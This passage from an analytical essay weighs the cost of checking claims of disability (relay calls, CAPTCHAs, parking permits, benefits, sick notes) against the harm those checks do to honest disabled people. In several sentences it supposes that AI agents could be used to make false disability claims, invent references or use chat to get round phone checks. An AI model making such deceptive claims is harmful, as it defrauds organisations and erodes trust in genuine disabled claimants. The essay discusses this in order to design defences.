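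According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. alleges fraud in AT&T Internet calling service for the deaf* (2012), the Justice Department alleged that AT&T had collected more than $16 million for a calling service that it knew Nigerian fraudsters were using, and that up to 95% of the calls were attempts to defraud merchants from abroad. AT&T asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the government was using a law against false billing to pursue an ordinary regulatory complaint (Fierce Network, *AT&T wants court to dismiss IP Relay scam case*). The 95% is an allegation about one company, but the fund that paid relay companies covered fraudulent minutes as well as genuine ones, so the companies had little financial reason to look closely for fraud.

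Some businesses began rejecting relay calls. If the allegation was right, a merchant who hung up on every AT&T relay call would have turned away an honest customer about once in every 20 calls. The National Association of the Deaf reports that the FCC reminded businesses in a 2007 notice that they can't refuse relay orders if they take telephone orders from the public. The FCC also listed signs of a fraudulent order in the notice, so merchants could still examine the order itself. The FCC doesn't say how many genuine callers businesses turned away.

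In June 2012 the FCC ended the exception for new users. They could now call only the emergency services until a company had verified them. Consumer groups accepted this but wanted companies to verify users within 72 hours. The FCC refused to set a limit, because it thought thorough checks mattered more and expected companies to hurry if they couldn't serve unverified users. It also expected little harm, since most genuine users had already registered. But the delay would still affect newcomers, such as people who had recently lost their hearing.

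In 2014 the FCC also suspended the emergency exception for a year while it considered new rules, so IP Relay providers no longer had to handle emergency calls from unverified users. The National Association of the Deaf had earlier told the agency about deaf people in car accidents who could reach 911 only through IP Relay. Registered users could still reach 911 this way, but people waiting for verification could not count on it.

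The consumer groups' original fear was reasonable, but the exception they won made the fraud easier, which contributed to businesses refusing deaf callers. The most useful checks seem to have been of a person's name and address, not their hearing. A fraudster abroad can claim a disability as easily as anyone else, but will find it harder to return a postcard sent to an American address.

Relay services could also help a fraudster with an AI agent, because the agent only has to type and a human operator speaks the words. Mandatory registration would at least force the fraudster to get a verified identity for each account. In 2026 the FCC proposed simplifying registration for relay users, while a related proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would introduce registration and verification for people who use older, analogue services.

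### Audio CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs have a similar history. Many websites offer blind people a recording of spoken words or numbers as an alternative to the visual puzzle. But software became good at transcribing speech, which made this alternative easy for bots to exploit. In 2017, researchers at the University of Maryland showed that a program using free speech-recognition services could solve about 85% of the audio puzzles in Google's reCAPTCHA.

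Google changed the recordings, and reCAPTCHA also withholds the audio puzzle from connections that appear to be sending automated requests. This leaves blind people on those connections without a puzzle they can use, while sighted people can still try the pictures. People who are both deaf and blind may be unable to use either version.

The audio puzzles were hard for people even before these restrictions. Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender reported in 2009 that blind participants solved fewer than half of them at the first attempt. They also found that an interface made for people who can't see the screen raised blind participants' success rate by 59%, so some of the difficulty came from careless design, not from the need to keep bots out. The study is too old to show how well blind people manage today's puzzles.

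Another provider, hCaptcha, has let disabled users register an email address and receive a cookie, a small browser file that lets them skip the puzzle. Software can register email addresses too, so providers have to limit the cookie's use, and the limit also applies to blind people. Other systems look for signs of automation and show most visitors no puzzle. This is easier for many disabled people, but someone who navigates with a keyboard or screen reader could look more like a bot than someone using a mouse.

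Software can now also solve many picture puzzles, so CAPTCHAs give websites less protection than they used to, though they still make those sites harder for blind people to use.

### How much suspicion disabled people face

The legal scholar Dorfman, in *Fear of the Disability Con*, surveyed 1,085 Americans in 2016 about the belief that people fake disabilities to get rights or benefits. Of the 246 disabled respondents, 58% said that in some situations they worried that others might doubt their disability. This figure doesn't show how often others actually doubted them.

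The public's level of suspicion is harder to determine. Dorfman's 2019 article on the survey gives an average of 3.32 on a five-point scale, where 5 is the most suspicious, and 3.51 for a question about the misuse of disabled parking permits. But Dorfman (2020) reports that only 46% of the same respondents thought such misuse was at least moderately common. Its percentages imply an average of at most about 2.7 for that question. The most likely explanation is that the 2019 article reversed the scale, in which case the public's average suspicion was slightly below the midpoint.

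Respondents to the survey also saw a photograph of a woman getting up from a wheelchair in a supermarket to reach some vegetables. Many wheelchair users can stand or walk a little, but about 24% of respondents thought it slightly or not at all likely that she was disabled, and another 26% thought it moderately likely. When respondents chose three emotions to describe their reaction, 503 picked compassion and 346 picked suspicion. This fits the earlier evidence that people have mixed feelings about disabled people.

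In the 2020 article, Dorfman describes an experiment in which 2,103 people read about a young man who parked in a disabled space with a permit. Some read that he dragged one leg, and others that he simply walked towards the shops. People were more suspicious of the man who walked normally, by about one point on a five-point scale. Whether the car park was full or nearly empty made no clear difference, so they weren't just annoyed about losing a space.

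Experiments about lines at Disneyland gave similar results. People were more suspicious of a man who walked up to the line for disabled visitors and showed a card than of a man in a wheelchair, whether the regular line had a two-hour wait or no wait.

Some of this difference is reasonable, because a limp is evidence of a disability. But the man who walked normally had a permit, which requires a certificate from a doctor or other health professional. Participants may have thought he had borrowed the permit. Either way, official proof reduced their doubts less than a visible sign did. Average suspicion in the parking experiment was still low, at 2.29 out of 5.

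People who ask for help by email or telephone can't show any visible sign of their need. If false claims by AI agents became common, trust in people with invisible disabilities and people who have to communicate in writing would probably fall the most.

Knowing a disabled person may not make someone more trusting. Non-disabled people with a disabled friend or relative were more suspicious than those without one in the 2016 survey, but less suspicious in the parking experiment. Dorfman suggests that people answer differently when they consider a specific case instead of abuse in general. An employee's opinion about how common fraud is may therefore not reliably predict how they treat a particular caller.

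### People who stop asking

Some disabled people avoid asking for help they are entitled to because they expect others to doubt them. One survey respondent, aged 47, had never requested a parking permit and was "terrified of being harassed". Another, aged 33, had heart disease and partial paralysis but let a permit lapse after strangers repeatedly shouted abuse. This respondent now sometimes leaves a shop if there is no parking space nearby. A third refused to use a permit during chemotherapy because of ridicule.

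Others hold back because they think someone else needs the help more. Terri, who has used a wheelchair since childhood, waited until she retired to get a service dog because she didn't want to deprive anyone else of one. A 63-year-old blind man asks people who drive him not to use disabled parking spaces, because he can walk and believes he doesn't qualify.

These accounts come from comments that 102 survey respondents chose to write and from interviews with 43 disabled people in the San Francisco area. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to write comments, and Dorfman found many of the interviewees through disability organisations. The accounts show that fear of disbelief stops some people from asking, but not how many.

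Members of the public can be poor judges of who is cheating. An Illinois official told Dorfman that the state receives emails from people who watch car parks and report drivers with no permit on display. The official estimated that about 70% of those drivers have a permit but forgot to display it. Such mistakes can also be dangerous. In Florida in 2018, a self-appointed guardian of disabled parking spaces stabbed and critically injured a man he suspected of faking a disability.

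An organisation that counts only the requests it refuses will miss people who need help but never ask. For example, if requests for accommodations fall after a bank introduces a stricter check, fraudsters may have gone elsewhere, disabled customers may have given up, or both.

### When objecting seems rude

Disabled people who ask for help can also make a bad impression if they object to how someone treats them. *Consequences for disabled people who confront patronizing help* (Stueven, 2021) summarises four studies in which the psychologist Katie Wang and her colleagues tested this with written scenarios. In one scenario, Mary, a blind woman who works full-time and travels alone, asks a passer-by for directions. In one version, the passer-by grabs her arm and insists on taking her to her destination. In another, the passer-by tells her to go home because it isn't safe for her to be out alone.

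Blind participants thought that grabbing Mary's arm and making a hostile remark to her were both highly inappropriate, but sighted participants thought that grabbing her arm was relatively appropriate. They also rated Mary as less warm when she objected to the unwanted help than when she objected to the hostile remark.

*Consequences of Confronting Patronizing Help for People with Disabilities* (2019) reports two of the studies in more detail. In the first, 137 participants rated blind people as ruder and less warm if the blind person had confronted someone who gave patronising help, and the blind person's gender made no difference. In the second, 368 participants also rated wheelchair users as less warm when they objected, but the drop was larger for blind people.

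Objecting politely may prevent the penalty. Thompson and Strickland-Hughes (2024), in *Help That Hurts*, asked 421 people to read about an older woman, with or without a cane, who received help she didn't need. When she objected politely, they rated her as warmer and more competent than they had before she objected. The two sets of studies differ in the woman's age as well as in how she objected, so politeness may not explain the different results.

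None of these studies involved a request for an accommodation, but the same reaction could affect such requests. A customer who has explained the same impairment to four employees may be short with the fifth, who may then be less willing to help. An AI agent can answer intrusive questions every time without showing irritation. Staff who take irritation as a sign of dishonesty could therefore favour the agent over the customer.

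### What proof costs

Disabled parking permits in the United States are an example of an ordinary requirement for proof. An applicant needs a certificate from a health professional, which usually means an appointment and often a fee. Temporary permits should last no more than six months, and even "permanent" ones usually need renewing every three to five years. Disabled people are more likely than others to be poor, so a seemingly small fee may matter a good deal to them.

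People with a genuine need can also struggle to prove it on paper. Dorfman mentions a woman in Florida whose treatment for brain cancer had damaged her short-term memory, so she could find her car only if she parked in a disabled space. She could walk, but the national guidelines on permits mostly concern walking, breathing and heart conditions. In Minnesota, colleges refused accommodations even to some students who had official documentation.

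An incomplete form isn't strong evidence of fraud. When California's state auditor examined 96 approved applications for parking permits, 70 (73%) lacked the full description of the disability that the law required. An official at the department that issues the permits told Dorfman that 90% of the applications still contained enough information to show that the person was permanently disabled. The official was defending the department's own decisions, but if both figures are right, rejecting every incomplete form would have turned away many people who qualified.

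Large numbers of people have lost benefits because of stricter rules. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration began checking every three years whether people on Social Security disability benefits were still disabled. Nearly half of the initial reviews ended the person's benefits, and about 200,000 people lost them within three years. Courts criticised the process as unfair, and in 1984 Congress set a new legal standard for the reviews. Some of those who lost benefits had presumably recovered, so the figure doesn't show how many the government wrongly removed.

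Better evidence comes from Social Security office closures, which make applying harder without changing who qualifies. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li, in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), found that after an office closed, applications for disability benefits in the surrounding area fell by 10%, while the number of people receiving them fell by 16%. If the closures had mainly discouraged people who didn't qualify, the number of recipients would have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications. The effect was largest for people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

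This result is a reason to be careful about using inconvenience to deter false claims. Honest people have to cope with a long form or a distant office on top of their disability. An AI agent can fill in the form in seconds and won't give up if the queue is long.

### Checks that rely on a voice, a face or a video call

People who can't speak can't use voice checks, and the checks can fail people who stammer or speak through a device. They also work badly for people with diseases such as ALS, whose voices may no longer match a recording made a few months earlier.

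Face checks can exclude people with several kinds of disability. Phone apps often ask users to centre their face in a frame and then blink, smile or turn their head, to check that the camera isn't pointed at a photograph. A blind person may not be able to see the frame, someone with facial paralysis may be unable to smile, and a tremor can make it hard to hold a phone or an identity card still. A video call with an employee avoids some of these problems, but a deaf person may need captions or an interpreter.

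A high average success rate can hide these failures. Santander's voice software failed to recognise Mr H, the customer with learning difficulties, only about 6% of the time. For most customers, such a failure means answering a few security questions, but Mr H struggled with those too. A fallback helps only if it doesn't depend on the ability the person lacks. A bank that measures each check separately won't notice when the same customer fails both.

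### What organisations may ask

American law allows different amounts of proof of disability to be requested in different settings. Applicants for parking permits need a medical certificate. If it isn't obvious why somebody has a service dog, a shop may ask only whether the dog is required because of a disability and what it has been trained to do. The shop can't ask for documents or a demonstration. Similarly, Dorfman says Disney can't require documents from visitors who request its disability pass. Employers, however, can ask for reasonable medical evidence when a worker's disability or need for an accommodation isn't obvious.

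These differences make some sense. One certificate for a parking permit covers years of journeys, but a blind person who had to show papers for a guide dog might have to do so several times a day. An employer may be agreeing to change someone's job permanently, so it has more reason than a shop to ask for evidence.

Officials can also change the rules when they think abuse has become common. Since 2021, US airlines have not had to accept emotional support animals as service animals, and they can require passengers to fill in a form about a service dog's health, behaviour and training.

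Courts once applied the Americans with Disabilities Act more strictly than Congress had intended. According to Dorfman, defendants won 92.7% of the cases that federal courts heard under the Act before 1998. The Supreme Court later interpreted "disability" narrowly, and some judges openly worried about people abusing the law. In 2008, Congress told courts to interpret the word broadly, so that cases would focus on discrimination and not on whether someone was disabled enough.

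In Britain, the Equality Act generally prevents employers from asking about a candidate's health before offering a job, because they could otherwise reject disabled people and give another reason. They may still ask whether someone needs an adjustment for the interview. The Act has no similar list of permitted questions for banks and shops, so what they may ask depends largely on the circumstances.

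Limits on asking about disability don't stop an organisation from checking identity. Santander invited Mr H to a branch to prove his identity rather than his learning difficulties. Checking identity is also more useful to a bank, because a thief may really be disabled, and a medical certificate wouldn't show whether the account belongs to them.

### How much abuse there is

The best figures on abuse come from parking. In California, about 15% of the permits that officials checked between 2013 and 2016 were being used fraudulently. Dorfman also reports an average citation rate of 11% in the state's undercover operations from April 2017 to April 2018, but the monthly totals add up to 2,959 citations from 29,071 vehicles, which is closer to 10%.

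These figures could be too high or too low. Officials ran the operations in busy places where the public had complained, so misuse may be rarer elsewhere. But they were looking for people who used someone else's permit or an invalid one. They would not have caught a driver who lied to a doctor to get a valid permit, which is closer to the false claims discussed here. Dorfman found no estimate of how often that happens.

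There is even less data on theme parks. Disney used to let disabled visitors and their companions skip the queues. In 2013, news outlets reported that wealthy families were hiring disabled people as guides so they could skip the queues too, and Disney changed the system that October. After that, Disney gave visitors with a disability pass a return time for each ride. A Disney manager later testified that more of the abuse came from visitors who invented a need for themselves than from those who hired guides. But Disney's evidence in court was mostly anecdotal, and the company blacked out the number of people using the old pass.

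Disney still didn't ask for medical proof, but lying became less rewarding because the pass no longer got anyone onto a ride at once. Disabled visitors didn't have to collect documents, but they had to go to a kiosk near each ride and plan their day around the return times. One autistic visitor, known in court as A.L., followed a strict routine and left early after waiting 40 minutes for a ride. He and others sued, and an appeals court revived their claims in 2018, but Disney won the trial that followed.

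Dorfman thinks Disney reacted to bad publicity and should perhaps have tolerated some abuse. He argues more generally that exaggerated fear of fraud discourages disabled people from using their rights and leads officials to write rules that exclude them. Administrators reply that abuse uses up money or places meant for disabled people and eventually erodes public support for a programme. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah has similarly warned that fake service dogs make people more sceptical of real ones.

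Both arguments have some support, but in different cases. Merchants had lost money to fraudsters using the relay service, and the FCC says their distrust led them to reject genuine callers. In parking, roughly one permit in ten was misused even at the places that attracted complaints, yet strangers confronted people who were entitled to park there. That rate is high enough to justify checking whether a permit belongs to the person using it, but not assuming that a young driver who can walk is a fraud.

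We can't predict from either case how many false claims AI agents will make. The people in the California figures had to turn up in person and risk a fine, and most of them presumably knew someone with a permit. The relay service is closer to what AI agents could do, because its users were anonymous, could call from anywhere and faced little risk. If the government's allegation was right, the share of false claims there was several times higher than in California.

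## When is checking worth its cost, and how can the cost be reduced?

Checking is worthwhile when the losses it prevents outweigh the harm it does to honest people. Even an accurate check can do more harm than good if few requests are false, so the share of false requests, called the base rate, matters a lot. AI agents could raise it sharply. Organisations can reduce the harm by making fewer things depend on a claim of need, and by saving strict checks for decisions that are hard to undo.

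### A simple model

Suppose an organisation has to choose between checking every request for an exception and checking none. Checking pays when

f × d × L > (1 − f) × (r × H + c)

where

- f is the base rate
- d is the share of false requests that the check catches
- L is the loss from granting a false request
- r is the share of true requests that the check wrongly refuses
- H is the harm of one wrongful refusal
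- c is the burden of being checked, such as the time it takes to find a document.

The left side is the average loss prevented per request, and the right side is the average harm to honest people.

In an invented example, the check catches 80% of false requests and wrongly refuses 5% of true ones. Granting a false request costs $1,000, a wrongful refusal does $500 of harm, and being checked costs an honest person $5. The check therefore costs each honest person $30 on average, which is the $5 plus 5% of $500. The table shows the results for 9,900 true requests.

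| False requests | False requests stopped | True requests refused | Loss prevented | Harm to honest people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 495 | $80,000 | $297,000 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 495 | $800,000 | $297,000 |

With 100 false requests, the check does nearly four times as much harm as good. If automation raises the number to 1,000, the check is clearly worthwhile, but the organisation still refuses 495 honest people. If it started checking only because of AI agents, it is refusing those people because others used software to make false requests.

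The check breaks even when about 3.6% of requests are false, or 371 false requests for every 9,900 true ones. Cutting wrongful refusals from 5% to 1% lowers the break-even rate to about 1.2%. Half of the remaining harm comes from the burden of being checked, so shortening the form would help as much as reducing wrongful refusals further.

### Guessing the base rate

In 2025 the US Social Security Administration greatly overestimated how common fraud was among benefit claims made by phone. That spring it began holding retirement and some other phone claims for three days so that software could check them for fraud. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), the checks slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25% and found only two claims out of more than 110,000 that were very likely to be fraudulent. The agency dropped the hold.

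The check caught those two claims, so they give f × d directly. If the hold cost each honest applicant only $5, the check would have broken even only if each false claim cost about $275,000. A false retirement claim could cost that much only if nobody noticed it for many years. This calculation doesn't include any fraud the check may have deterred.

Fortune (2025) quotes an official who told Fox that 40% of calls to the agency came from fraudsters. At that rate, the check in the invented example would prevent almost 18 times as much loss as the harm it caused. But the figure seems to have been about calls to change bank details, which involve a different kind of fraud from false claims for benefits.

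The agency kept stricter checks on changes to bank details. In about four weeks, these checks flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers, and up to 72% of the people flagged didn't try again. The agency called this a strong sign that many of the requests weren't legitimate. Nextgov/FCW points out that some could have come from legitimate claimants who gave up, and the study of office closures described earlier is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Thoroughly investigating a small random sample of requests would give a better estimate of the share that aren't legitimate than counting the people who don't try again.

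### What the model leaves out

The simple model includes only people who ask. If a new form discourages 1,000 eligible people from applying, none of them appears among the 495 wrongful refusals. *Transfer program complexity and the take-up of social benefits* (Kleven and Kopczuk, 2011) models this effect in welfare programmes. More rigorous screening can target benefits more accurately, but it also makes applying more complicated, so some eligible people don't apply. The simple model also leaves out the organisation's own costs, such as staff time.

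A check that catches 80% of false requests this month may catch far fewer once fraudsters learn what it tests for, and an organisation may respond by demanding more proof. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem with a mathematical model in which an institution publishes its rule for accepting people, and people can spend money or effort to change what they present to it. For example, borrowers sometimes open extra credit lines to improve their credit scores. A lender who knows this can require a higher score, but creditworthy borrowers then have to reach it too.

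Milli and colleagues measured the average burden that qualified people must bear to be accepted. They proved that this burden always rises when an institution becomes more accurate by anticipating this kind of gaming. It can rise most for disadvantaged groups.

The proof assumes that a more convincing application takes more effort, which is hardly true for AI agents. It also deals with applying a stricter standard to the same information. A check that brings in new information, such as a code sent to a known phone number, may catch more liars without adding much work for honest people.

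### The objection that access is a right

A more basic objection is that, in the model, enough prevented fraud can outweigh any amount of harm to disabled people. If equal access is a right, a wheelchair user shouldn't have to put up with worse treatment because other people lie.

American rules on tickets for accessible seats take this view to some extent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 35.138 Ticketing* bars public venues from asking for proof of disability, such as a doctor's note, before selling these seats. Corada's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in State and Local Government Services* gives the Justice Department's reasons. Venue managers and disability groups had told the department that fraud was a pressing concern, and someone suggested making buyers of accessible seats collect their tickets at the box office and go straight in. The department rejected this as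 discriminatory because other spectators didn't have to do it, without asking how many fraudsters the rule would have stopped.

The usual reply is that every procedure makes mistakes, and somebody has to bear them. In Kleven and Kopczuk's model, even the best possible programme wrongly accepts some people and wrongly rejects others. When venues ask for no proof, some accessible seats go to people who don't need them, and a wheelchair user may find none left. The people who lose those seats are disabled too, and they have the same right to attend. 92.9 NIN's *How Taylor Swift's Eras Tour and Other Concerts Highlight the Music Industry's Problem With ADA Seating* reports that resellers bought accessible seats for the singer's 2023 tour for profit. The report relies largely on social media posts, so it doesn't show how common this was.

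This reply is correct that nobody can have a right to a procedure without errors, but it doesn't follow that an organisation may weigh one person's access against another person's money however it likes. A reasonable compromise is to rule out procedures that treat disabled people worse than other customers, and then use the model to choose among the rest. The first step would rule out compulsory collection at the box office but allow ushers to speak to people in the seating area, as the department does.

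### Giving everyone the option

If everyone can have something, nobody needs to claim a disability to get it. For more than fifty years, Southwest Airlines passengers chose their seats as they boarded, so those who boarded early got better seats. According to Black Enterprise's *Southwest Airlines Procedure Updates Close Wheelchair Boarding Loophole*, some passengers asked for a wheelchair mainly to board first, and federal rules required the airline to accept such requests without challenge. Yamat (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the airline began assigning seats on 27 January 2026 and that anyone can now pay extra for a preferred one.

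Wheelchair requests on flights serving San Juan reportedly fell by 80% afterwards. The figure came from an airport manager and reached Jetsetter Guide's *Southwest Offers Some Wheelchair Users Free Premium Seats* through another website. Southwest publishes no totals, so this is weak evidence. Some of the passengers who stopped requesting wheelchairs may also have had a real need. Someone with a bad knee, for example, might have asked for one only to be sure of an aisle seat. The airline now offers some wheelchair users free seats with extra legroom, which could restore some of the incentive to make false requests.

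Portland, Oregon, instead ended free parking at city meters for most drivers with a disabled parking placard in July 2014. Wheelchair users still parked free. Streetsblog USA (2014) reports that in a central area with about 1,850 metered spaces, the number occupied by cars with placards fell from 450 to 105 in a year.

The fall doesn't show that three-quarters of these drivers had been cheating, because free parking also attracts people who are entitled to it. Fox News' *New Portland meter rules anger advocates for the disabled* reports disability advocates' explanation that some drivers couldn't afford to pay. The City of Portland still gives placard holders extra time, letting them pay for two hours in a two-hour zone and stay for three. Unlike free parking, which is worth the same to anyone, extra time is most useful to someone who walks slowly.

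A bank could offer text chat to every customer, so that a caller gains nothing by claiming to be deaf. This is safe only if the chat has checks as strong as those on the telephone. If its checks were weaker, an AI agent could use the chat to avoid the telephone checks without having to claim a disability.

### Offering more than one way to verify

Offering a second check can help honest people who fail the first. In the invented example, suppose that anyone refused can try another check that is just as accurate, and that the two results are independent. Only 0.25% of honest people would fail both, down from 5%. But liars could also try again, so the share caught would fall from 80% to 64%. The second check would be worth adding if fewer than about 13% of requests were false. Above that, the extra fraud would outweigh the benefit to honest people.

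Real results are rarely independent. Mr H's learning difficulties would have counted against him in any check that relied on memory, so a second route needs to depend on a different ability. Identiverse's *Understanding NIST Digital Identity Guidelines* (2023), a set of slides on a draft of the guidelines, describes a route that depends on another person. Besides the trained referees discussed earlier, an organisation can accept an "applicant reference", somebody who knows the applicant's identity and circumstances. The reference must have passed an identity check at least as strict as the one the applicant is trying to pass. An AI agent could easily invent a reference, but the invented person would also have to pass that check.

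Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many people such references help. Responding to NIST's draft, Temple University's iLIT and NYU's Digital Welfare State & Human Rights Project (2023) objected that it treated failed checks as the only source of risk, although a process can also harm people who don't fail it. In the model, treating risk this way would mean counting r but not c. In the final version, NIST tells organisations to consider customers' experience when managing risk.

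The Social Security Administration had planned to make people claim online or in person. According to PLANADVISER's *Amid Some Confusion, Social Security Begins Use of New Anti-Fraud Measures*, it then let people who couldn't use an online account complete their claims by phone, and required a visit only if something looked irregular. This spared most of them a trip, but everyone who claimed a retirement benefit by phone still had to wait for the software to check their claims.

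### Checking permission instead of diagnosis

Staff can check whether someone is entitled to an exception without learning anything about the person's health. Under the 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, public bodies must accept a state-issued disabled parking placard or card as proof that someone uses a powered device, such as a Segway, because of a mobility disability. The placard or card must belong to the person showing it. If someone has neither, staff must take their word unless something they can see contradicts it.

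The card spares people from explaining their condition at every entrance, because a health professional has already certified it. Taking someone's word would be riskier by phone or email than in person, because staff can't see anything that might contradict it. A bank could instead verify a customer once, record that they use text chat or a named assistant, and afterwards check only that a request comes from that customer or assistant. An AI agent acting for a blind customer would then have to show that it has the customer's permission, and nobody would need to discuss their eyesight. It is unclear how well this works in practice, because we lack evidence on how often people abuse the rule for powered devices.

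### Granting small requests without proof

Staff can accept more mistakes if undoing them costs little. In the invented example, cutting the loss per false request from $1,000 to $100 would raise the break-even base rate from 3.6% to about 27%.

The ticket rules adjust the amount of proof in this way. A venue may ask whether the buyer, or the person they are buying for, needs an accessible seat, and for a series of events it may ask for a written statement. It may investigate a buyer only when it has good cause to suspect fraud. Venues can also warn buyers that anyone who lies may have to move to another seat. Moving them reverses the decision, but this is possible only if somebody notices the lie and another seat is free. On the 2023 tour, some people who had bought accessible seats without realising it tried to exchange them, and the venue or ticket seller refused.

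Short sick leave is another fairly small request, and a large experiment has tested checks on it. In the second half of 1988, two Swedish regions with about 310,000 insured people changed when workers had to produce a doctor's note. Those born on odd dates needed one from the eighth day of an absence, and those born on even dates from the fifteenth. Hesselius, Johansson and Hartman (2013), in *Monitoring sickness insurance claimants*, found that allowing the extra week without a note made absences 6.6% longer on average, but not more frequent.

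Yakymovych (2024), in *Medical certificates and sickness absence*, compared the value of the lost work with the cost of the doctors' visits, using 2022 prices. Requiring the earlier note from everyone returned 87% of what it cost. The true return is probably lower, because the calculation leaves out patients' time and the harm when people go back to work too soon.

Requiring the earlier note only from workers who had taken a lot of sick leave could pay for itself, because their absences responded more to the rule. But people who are often off sick may have worse health, so this policy would put much of the burden on people who are really ill. Yakymovych prefers it to targeting by income or sex, which would predict behaviour well but be unfair. Targeting by past sick leave is less unfair, but someone with a chronic illness could reasonably object.

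A Norwegian municipality let its employees take sick leave without a doctor's note, but they had to call their manager and take part in a counselling programme. *Skipping the doctor* (Ferman, Torsvik and Vaage, 2021) ruled out a large rise in absence and found that absence fell among women. The study covered only one employer, and the call to the manager may have partly replaced the doctor's check, since it is harder to lie to somebody who will see you next week. An organisation that deals with strangers online doesn't have that advantage.

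Several Canadian provinces now restrict sick notes for short absences. Norton Rose Fulbright says that British Columbia's ban covers two short absences a year, and that employers can still ask for medical information when deciding on an accommodation. Manitoba's limits were due to take effect on 1 October 2026, so it is too early for good evidence of their effects. DLA Piper's *Sick of sick notes* expects employers to pay more attention to the frequency, timing and length of absences. Organisations could likewise look for patterns in small requests from AI agents instead of checking each one. A single request to waive a $5 fee because of hardship tells staff little, but a thousand such requests linked to the same bank account are a good reason to investigate.
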